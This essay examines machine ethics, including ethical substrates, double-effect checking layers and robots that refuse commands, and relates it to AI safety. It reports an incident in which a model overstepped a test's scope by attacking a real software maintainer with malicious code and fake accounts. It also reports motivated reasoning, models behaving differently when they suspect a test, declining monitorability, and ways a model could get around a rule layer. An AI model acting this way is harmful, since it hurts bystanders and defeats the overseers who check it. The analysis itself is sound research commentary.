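Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on" component. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that ethical controls above the operating system are "dangerously brittle". One reason is that people can remove them. Terrorists who stole a military robot could delete its ethical software and use the rest, much as drivers disable the speed limiters in their cars. The other reason is that modules that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

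They propose an *ethical substrate*, a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and its higher-level reasoning. Every plan would have to pass through it, and ideally every change to the robot's software would too, including new modules from companies with no knowledge of ethics.

They illustrate the need for it with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company adds an empathy module called COLT to robots that care for dying patients. One patient has leukaemia and a six-year-old daughter who will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT decides that the robot should do the same.

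The chapter reduces a similar case to a few formulas, in which Ob means "it is obligatory that". Besides COLT, the robot has a module called GEN that gathers information.

1. Ob(take-care-of-needs), from COLT.
2. needs-money, from GEN: the patient needs money.
3. ¬other-legal-activity, from GEN: the robot has no legal way to get money.
4. (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) → give-money.
5. give-money → have-money.
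6. have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity).
7. sell-drug → illegal-act.
8. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Suppose the robot takes care of the patient's needs, as line 1 requires. It must then give the patient money (lines 2 and 4), which it must first have (line 5). Since it has no legal way to get money, it must sell drugs (lines 3 and 6). That is illegal (line 7), and line 8 forbids it.

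A local check tests each module separately against the robot's general knowledge, and both modules pass. COLT's check doesn't include the patient's need for money, and GEN's doesn't include the ban on illegal acts. The substrate instead combines the robot's knowledge and ethical code with everything the modules declare, and checks whether a contradiction follows. The theorem prover SNARK found one.

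The example uses standard deontic logic for simplicity, despite Chisholm's paradox. In that logic, breaking a prohibition does not in itself produce a contradiction. The simplest way to get one is to assume the robot does everything it ought to do and nothing it ought not to. The intensive-care example relied on a similar assumption of obedience.

When the substrate finds a conflict, the robot could reject the newest module, or it could look for the smallest set of changes that removes the contradiction and update the modules to match.

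Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the lab's own 2006 method checked only locally. This is a significant concession, because a robot could have passed that check and still sold drugs. Their argument about combinations is strong and applies to any robot whose parts come from different suppliers. But the prover found the conflict only because someone had recorded that selling drugs is illegal. In a footnote, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine COLT inventing an equally addictive drug that no law yet covers, and line 7 would not catch that. The substrate also depends on each module's self-description being accurate, which is harder to ensure for learned modules.

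The argument about removal is weaker, because thieves who have the robot could also replace its operating system, although this would take more skill than deleting a program.

In 2015 the lab had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level, and by 2021 it had still not completed the integration. Engineers would also need to verify the substrate, which very few people are trained to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took some hope from a US defence programme that turned parts of software verification into games for non-experts.

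### The Navy project and moral competence

The lab has also worked with Scheutz, whose robots already combine language, perception and action. The US Office of Naval Research funded a joint project in 2014. The project brought together researchers from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Georgetown and Yale, according to its Tufts University web page, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*. Scheutz, the principal investigator, told Rensselaer that moral competence is roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, argued in an interview with Brown University (2014) that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical" as they make more decisions around people.

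Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divide human moral competence into four components:

- a system of norms, with the language and concepts to discuss them
- moral cognition and emotion
- moral decision-making and action
- moral communication

The lab's proofs mainly concern how a robot reasons and decides. The lab contributed to the project a stack of four reasoning layers for DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), the architecture that runs Scheutz's robots. The lower three follow the lab's layered design, from shallow processing through analogy to DCEC. The top layer adds counterfactuals such as "If Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived." The ordinary logical "if" cannot express these, because it makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Once a layer finds a solution, the stack returns it to DIARC.

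Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this arrangement does not meet their own requirement. DIARC consults the stack only when a situation seems ethically charged, and changes to the robot's modules bypass it.

Bringsjord told Rensselaer that robots need this deeper reasoning because no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every situation in war. In the project's example, a robot medic carrying urgent medication meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. It has to decide whether to stop, and then whether it may cause him extreme pain with treatment that could save his life. But a theorem prover also starts from a finite set of formulas. It can reach conclusions nobody wrote down, but only about things the formulas mention.

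The RAIR Lab gave a simulated robot a simpler dilemma, partly in response to a robot that Winfield and two colleagues had built. That robot could not decide which of two humans to save and let both die. The lab's robot must treat two wounded soldiers with one health pack. It detects that its obligations conflict and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces a choice. The search for a way to help both soldiers is the more interesting achievement, because a coin toss would also have prevented paralysis.

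### A robot that refuses commands

Scheutz's approach puts more emphasis on the exchange between robot and human. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five things a robot should consider before accepting a command: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would violate a norm. The last two enter one rule:

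obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The agent α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission not to. A supervisor's wishes normally create an obligation. If φ might harm anyone, including the robot, every agent has permission not to do it.

In the demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot at the edge of a raised surface to walk forward. The robot accepts the goal, but its sonar detects no support ahead, so it stops and explains why. When the person repeats the command, the robot already believes there is no support, so it infers that walking would be unsafe and refuses before trying. The person then promises to catch it. The promise counts as an exception to the safety rule, and at the next command the robot walks forward.

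Only the second refusal follows from the norm, since the first was a failed action. The norm protected the robot itself, which is one reason Winfield and colleagues hesitate to say it reasons about ethics. Even so, the example includes things the lab's proofs leave out. The sonar supplied a premise nobody had programmed, and the conversation let the person learn the reason for the refusal and respond to it.

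Later work extends this. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams describe robots that check whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to do so, and that give their reasons when they refuse. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues also study how a robot should word its refusal.

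The project also studied the norms people hold. In a paper listed by Tufts University, Malle, Scheutz and others found that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a code written for nurses will suit its robots.

Scheutz shares some of the lab's concern for proof. He and Thomas Arnold argued for verification over tests like the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, because such tests assess a machine's decisions without examining its reasoning.

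### Perception and other people's minds

Even a very simple code can be hard to enforce. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of drink cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But if the operator positions the robot in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it knocks the tower down, because it has no rule linking forward movement to the tower's collapse.

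A programmer can add that rule, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without considering them all. Adding rules helps the robot catch consequences it would otherwise miss, but with too many it spends its time calculating instead of acting.

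The operator can also lie. If the robot believes everything it hears, the operator can tell it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is actually green. If it trusts its own sensors instead, the operator can claim that the owner gave the tower away. Briggs imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has given an unethical order. It resists the liar, but also ignores users who forgot which tower was which. He suggests that the robot ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and still wants it done, though a liar can answer those questions falsely too.

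The robot that walked off the edge had the same weakness, since it accepted the promise to catch it without checking. DCEC can represent what an operator believes and intends, which Briggs's robot would need, but it does not give a robot a way to discover those beliefs from what the operator says and does. Briggs points to two of Arkin's devices as partial remedies. An identified operator could override a robot paralysed by calculation, and the guilt variable could make a robot more cautious after an error it can't diagnose, but neither would prevent the operator from deceiving the robot the first time.

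### Terms whose application is not fixed

John Licato, who worked on the Navy project while at the RAIR Lab, raises a problem that would remain even if the robot saw everything correctly. In *Scenarios and Recommendations for Ethical Interpretive AI*, Licato, Marji and Abraham (2019) argue that any machine with non-trivial ethical rules will meet cases in which the scope of those rules is in doubt. This is because many terms have an *open texture*, which means that however carefully people define them, it can be unclear whether they apply to some cases.

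*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (Licato, 2021) adapts a famous example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A guard robot enforces the rule "No vehicles in the park" and throws out a child's toy car. Its owners change the rule to cover only motorised vehicles, but the robot then classifies a motorised wheelchair as a violation. They add a neural network trained on similar cases, and the robot classifies new motorcycles correctly but also keeps out an ambulance. When a group arrives on nearly identical mini-mopeds, the robot sends away riders whose mopeds it rates 50.01% likely to be vehicles and ignores those whose mopeds it rates at 49.99%.

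Open texture also affects the rules in this section. Briggs and Scheutz define an unsafe action as one that might harm an agent, but people still have to decide what counts as harm. A proof can show that harmful actions are forbidden without settling whether the pain of setting a broken leg is a harm. The 2006 method calls in humans when its provers reach no verdict, but a misapplied term can lead the provers to a definite verdict that is wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not address open texture in their 2015 chapter.

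Licato wants machines to weigh arguments about what a rule means, as lawyers do. These arguments might appeal to a term's ordinary meaning, the rule's purpose, and precedent. The machine would then act on the interpretation whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat. This seems sensible, but it gives up some of the certainty that made proof attractive, because a new argument could overturn the interpretation a proof depends on.

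Language models can now produce such arguments easily, but the models may disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five open models apply rules to 1,000 scenarios, and ranked the rules by entropy, a measure of how uncertain or divided the judgments were. The 20 rules with the highest entropy included one against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". The models had no instructions on how to interpret the rules, so providing some might reduce the variation.

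### Ethical machinery turned to harmful ends

A robot with enough information about people to help them may also be able to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The "human" had to choose between two buttons, one with a reward and the other with a penalty, and only its robot assistant had information about which was which.

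About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up. It then scored each robot's outcome by its distance from the wrong button. Let *h* be the human's score and *e* the assistant's own. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that determined which score the assistant tried to maximise:

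| Version | Maximises | When the human heads for the right button | When the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | h | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | e | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The experiment shows how easily someone can reverse a robot's goals while keeping its knowledge and skills. It probably exaggerates the resulting harm, because the stand-in always went where the assistant pointed, whereas a real person who kept losing would soon stop trusting the assistant.

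The assistant used numerical scores instead of proofs, but using logic would not remove the problem. A prover works equally well from a cruel code, as the harshest code in the intensive-care example showed. The lab's substrate would partly address this problem by making it harder for a thief to remove a good code. But it would not stop owners from installing a bad one, and the lab leaves that choice to them because it is neutral between ethical theories.

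Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop determined designers or hackers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires law and regulation. Winfield and colleagues later proposed that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and members of civil society examine the rules of any machine that reasons about ethics. The machine would log every ethical decision, and the panel might review all of them during a probationary period.

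## Systems that learn, and AI safety research

A panel can examine a machine's ethical rules only if someone has written them down. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, so it may have no such rules. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed the RAIR Lab's main response to this problem, a checking layer that applies the doctrine of double effect to the actions of another system, which may be a neural network. Their proposal predates today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and now also act as agents that write code and use the internet.

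### The doctrine of double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose this doctrine partly because people seem to follow it. They cite experiments in which a large number of participants made choices that fitted the doctrine, whatever their ethical views and backgrounds. In their version, an agent may perform an action if:

1. the action is not forbidden
2. its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, γ
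3. the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones
5. the agent would rather not have been in a situation that required the action, if it has bad effects.

They left the fifth condition out of the formal version, because it needs counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute. The second becomes

Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ (f in I) μ(f, y) − Σ (f in T) μ(f, y) ] > γ

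Here t is the time of the action and H is how far ahead the system looks. I is the set of conditions that the action starts, T is the set that it ends, and μ(f, y) is the value of condition f at time y.

In the first test case, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. The agent can switch it to a second track, where it will kill one person. Each death has a value of −1, everything else is 0, and γ is 0.5.

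The prover finds no proof that switching is forbidden, so the first condition holds. Switching starts one bad condition, the third person's death, worth −1. If the two deaths it prevents count as bad conditions that it ends, worth −2, then the net benefit at each moment after the danger has passed is −1 − (−2) = 1, and the second condition holds.

To check the third condition, the system starts with a formula stating that the agent ought to save the two people. It uses DCEC's rule linking obligations to intentions to prove that the agent intends to save them, and it finds no proof that the agent intends the third person's death. To check the fourth, it removes the formulas that mention the third person and tests whether the other two still survive. They do, because the switch diverts the trolley whether or not anyone is on the second track.

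In the second test case there is no switch, and the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. The trolley would kill the other two if that person weren't there, so the death is a means of saving them and the action fails the fourth condition. The prover took 0.57 seconds to check prohibitions and intentions for both cases, and less than half a second for each check on means.

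These are the verdicts most people give. But the programmers supplied the values and the obligation, and the agent's intention followed from the obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test for means is also rough. It becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object, as when someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks.

The layer's standard is also weaker than that of the lab's 2006 method, which required a proof that an action was permissible. An action passes the first condition if the prover finds no proof that it is forbidden, and passes part of the third if the prover finds no proof of a bad intention. A system that revealed its good intentions and concealed its bad ones would pass both parts of the third condition.

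### A layer for any architecture

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that engineers can build the doctrine into a new system or add it as a layer to an existing one, of any architecture, as long as the system "exposes a few parameters". Engineers need access to the system's intentions because two systems can take the same action for different reasons. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one car has learned to like killing dogs and intended to kill this one, only the other car complies with the doctrine.

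Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also explain why engineers cannot infer a system's intentions from its values. Most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because they know they probably won't. At a minimum, the layer must therefore establish what the system intends and what it is prohibited from doing. They call this the "gray box" requirement. They accept that a complete black box would be impossible to verify, and that asking it about its intentions would mean relying on its honesty.

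A conventional planning program meets the requirement easily, since its programmers give it an explicit goal and list the effects of each action. But the requirement is incomplete, because the second condition also needs a forecast of the action's effects and a value for each, and the fourth needs an account of what causes what. The 2017 version cannot handle uncertainty in any of these. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord planned to correct this with a probabilistic version of DCEC.

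The lab's researchers argue that logic can describe any module. In a passage that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce in their slides, they point out that theorem proving in first-order logic can simulate any computation, including a neural network's. This is true but does not help much here, because one could write out all of a network's arithmetic as formulas without any of them stating what the network intends.

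In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz (2017) examined whether a system could learn the right values through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes people's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. They argued that ethical judgment involves more than a model of behaviour, because norms also concern what happens over time and what someone would have done in other circumstances. For example, a person who has never stolen may be honest or may never have had the chance. They favoured a hybrid approach that keeps explicit norms, as Kim and colleagues later did.

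Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite this paper twice, once on the difficulty of learning a utility function and once to support their doubt that existing methods could learn a principle as intricate as double effect. That doubt looks weaker now that language models can explain the doctrine and apply it to trolley cases, although a model that does this could still fail to follow the doctrine in its own actions.

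### What language models say and what they do

Training a language model produces billions of numbers, none of them labelled as an intention, a forecast or a value. To use the doctrine, engineers would have to ask the model, read the reasoning it writes before acting, or inspect its internal states. An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about the first two methods.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software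 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in simulation. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's history. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

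After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models.

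The lab had considered a similar failure in robots. Its researchers borrowed the term *akrasia*, or weakness of will, and defined it with eight conditions. Roughly, an agent believes it ought to do one thing, desires to do another that it knows would prevent the first, acts on the desire, and later believes it should have done otherwise. They demonstrated the definition with two real robots tempted to break the principles of just war, and asked how engineers could prevent robots from behaving this way.

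Mythos 5 fits this definition only in part. It gave the right answer to a separate question, but during the task it often stated that its targets were simulated, or did not consider harm at all. One of its justifications was that the maintainer was probably an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues judged some of the justifications clearly invalid, and all of those supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", which seems a better description than weakness of will.

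The gap is partly good news for anyone building a checking layer. If a model correctly says that an attack will harm someone, a separate program could ask it about the harm first and block the attack based on the answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, says that models understand morality far better than they behave, and that developers could similarly use this understanding to train better conduct.

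But the layer would have been least reliable in the situation closest to the original one. With few or no additions to its summary, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated. If the layer had used that description as a premise, its forecast would have contained no human victim, and it could have produced a valid proof that the attack was harmless. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough either, because only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

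### Models that suspect a test

Even thorough testing before release can reveal a model's intentions only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. Of the seven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 lacked the gap, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being evaluated, and such suspicion generally led models not to attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

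Newer models have made this harder. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's more recent models more often suspected they were in an alignment evaluation. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from AISI's pre-release tests of models that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

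Inspecting a model's internal states comes closest to meeting the gray box requirement. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This was the case in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema finds the wording of the results unclear and complains that Anthropic does not estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Even a clear score would be a judgment that could be wrong, and a logic that cannot represent uncertainty cannot use such judgments properly.

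In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) doubts that a rule-based layer could supervise a far more capable language model, since the model could get around the rules or learn to appear compliant. This argument is persuasive when the layer has to interpret an action, but less so when it controls a few well-defined actions. For example, a program can block all code submissions to outside projects without being more capable than the model, although the model may try another route.

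Brophy would instead judge models mainly by their observable behaviour, using ten criteria such as sensitivity to context and openness to correction. Test awareness is a serious problem for this approach too, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently after release.

### Codes in plain language

Developers now train language models on ethical codes written in plain English, whereas the lab translates such codes into formulas. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly explains values and the reasons for them, but it also has a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's.

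Such codes don't have to be translated, and models can apply them to situations their writers never considered. But a model trained on a code may still disobey it. The constitution tells Claude that, if it suspects a test, "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Mythos 5 did the opposite when it treated a real maintainer as simulated. In 2023, when language models were already in wide use, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still looked forward to making formal verification a requirement.

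One compromise would be for a language model to translate the code and for a theorem prover to do the reasoning. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on how models handle the logic of obligation. They gave five models from 2024 a set of 640 short problems, each asking whether one statement about duty or permission follows from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best:

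| How GPT-4o received the problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 84.22% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 85.31% |
| With one solved example of each pattern | 97.03% |

With instructions only, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the statements agreed with common sense and about 72% of the time when they did not. That drop is worrying in a system that might have to apply an unfamiliar code. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

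Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In one problem, the premise is that you must look after your health, and Ozeki and colleagues count the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so as valid. GPT-4o answered that the inference is invalid because a duty is not optional, which is a reasonable reading of the English. Translating "can choose to" as the logician's "is permitted to" would make the inference valid but lose this difference in meaning, and a prover could not detect the loss because it processes only the formulas.

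Another weakness of tests of moral judgment is that they often pick out the morally relevant features in advance. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate moral judgment in language models and found that almost all of them do this. Only one gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. The Andersons' ethicists similarly picked out the features for GenEth. In AISI's incident, the hard part was noticing that there was a real person at the other end.

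### The safety field's objections

Some AI safety researchers rejected machine ethics long before language models could act as agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Roman Yampolskiy (2013) argued that trying to let machines make ethical decisions was misguided. He wrote that people do not agree on a single ethical code, and that a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as humans do. He wanted a science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves.

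Yampolskiy's alternative is closer to the lab's programme than his criticism suggests. Both want proof, and the lab never proposed to copy average human conduct. The lab handles ethical disagreement by letting a robot's overseers choose its ethical code, but this does not help people outside the hospital or army who dislike the choice. Yampolskiy's call for safety instead of ethics does not avoid the problem either, since someone must still decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. His point about self-improvement is stronger. The lab's ethical substrate would check new modules, but a machine that redesigns its own reasoning is much harder to check.

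In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage accepted that machine ethics could make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a technical solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society. The lab can agree with much of this. Its proofs are conditional on their premises, and its advice about where not to use robots has no effect if a company or government ignores it.

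Bringsjord shares the safety field's concern about dangerous machines. In their 2019 slides, Bringsjord and Giancola say that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous and might destroy us. They call this the "PAID Problem" and offer the lab's logics as the remedy.

He disagrees with many safety researchers about the Singularity, the idea that machines will design ever more intelligent machines until they far surpass humans. *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), which he wrote with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, argues that this belief rests on faith because neither the rational arguments nor the empirical evidence for it is good enough. The paper does not rule out the Singularity. Doubting the Singularity is consistent with worrying about dangerous machines, because a machine can be dangerous without being able to improve itself. Since 2012, however,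 AI systems have begun to do expert work in mathematics and programming. This gives believers some evidence, though it does not establish that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some safety researchers now pursue a programme that resembles the lab's. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

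| | The lab's 2006 method | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the world | Formulas about the workplace | A world model, which may include probabilities |
| Standard of conduct | An ethical code in deontic logic | A safety specification |
| What the proof covers | Whether actions are permissible | Whether the system's effects are acceptable |

The resemblance does not show that either group influenced the other. The newer programme has two advantages for learned systems. Its verifier can work with a limit on the probability of harm, whereas the 2017 layer cannot handle uncertainty. And a specification about effects does not require anyone to know what a neural network intends. However, such a specification cannot distinguish harm that an agent intends from harm that it merely foresees, which is the central distinction in double effect.

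Both programmes face the objection that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. In AISI's incident, for example, one could prove that the attack harmed nobody if the world model treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that people should be able to inspect the world model separately, so that a convenient assumption cannot be used to justify a system's actions. A cautious model would also give some probability to the maintainer being real, and the attack might then exceed the limit on harm. This is a good reply for a narrow task such as controlling a medical device, but the internet is much harder to model because an agent may meet millions of people and programs there that no one described in advance.

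Both programmes also need someone to write the proofs. In 2015 the lab worried that too few people were trained in verification. That shortage may matter less now, because AI systems that can write programs and proofs could probably do much of the work.

More theorem proving would not supply an ethical specification, however. Mathematicians who set out to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, by rewriting its proof so that a computer could check every step, already had a proof and agreed on what the theorem states: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A proof checker could therefore reject any faulty step. An ethical project would lack both advantages. For a care robot, someone would first have to write down what counts as harm, how much weight a patient's refusal has, and what is true on the ward that night. If any of these were wrong, an AI system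 could still produce a valid proof, and the checker would accept it.
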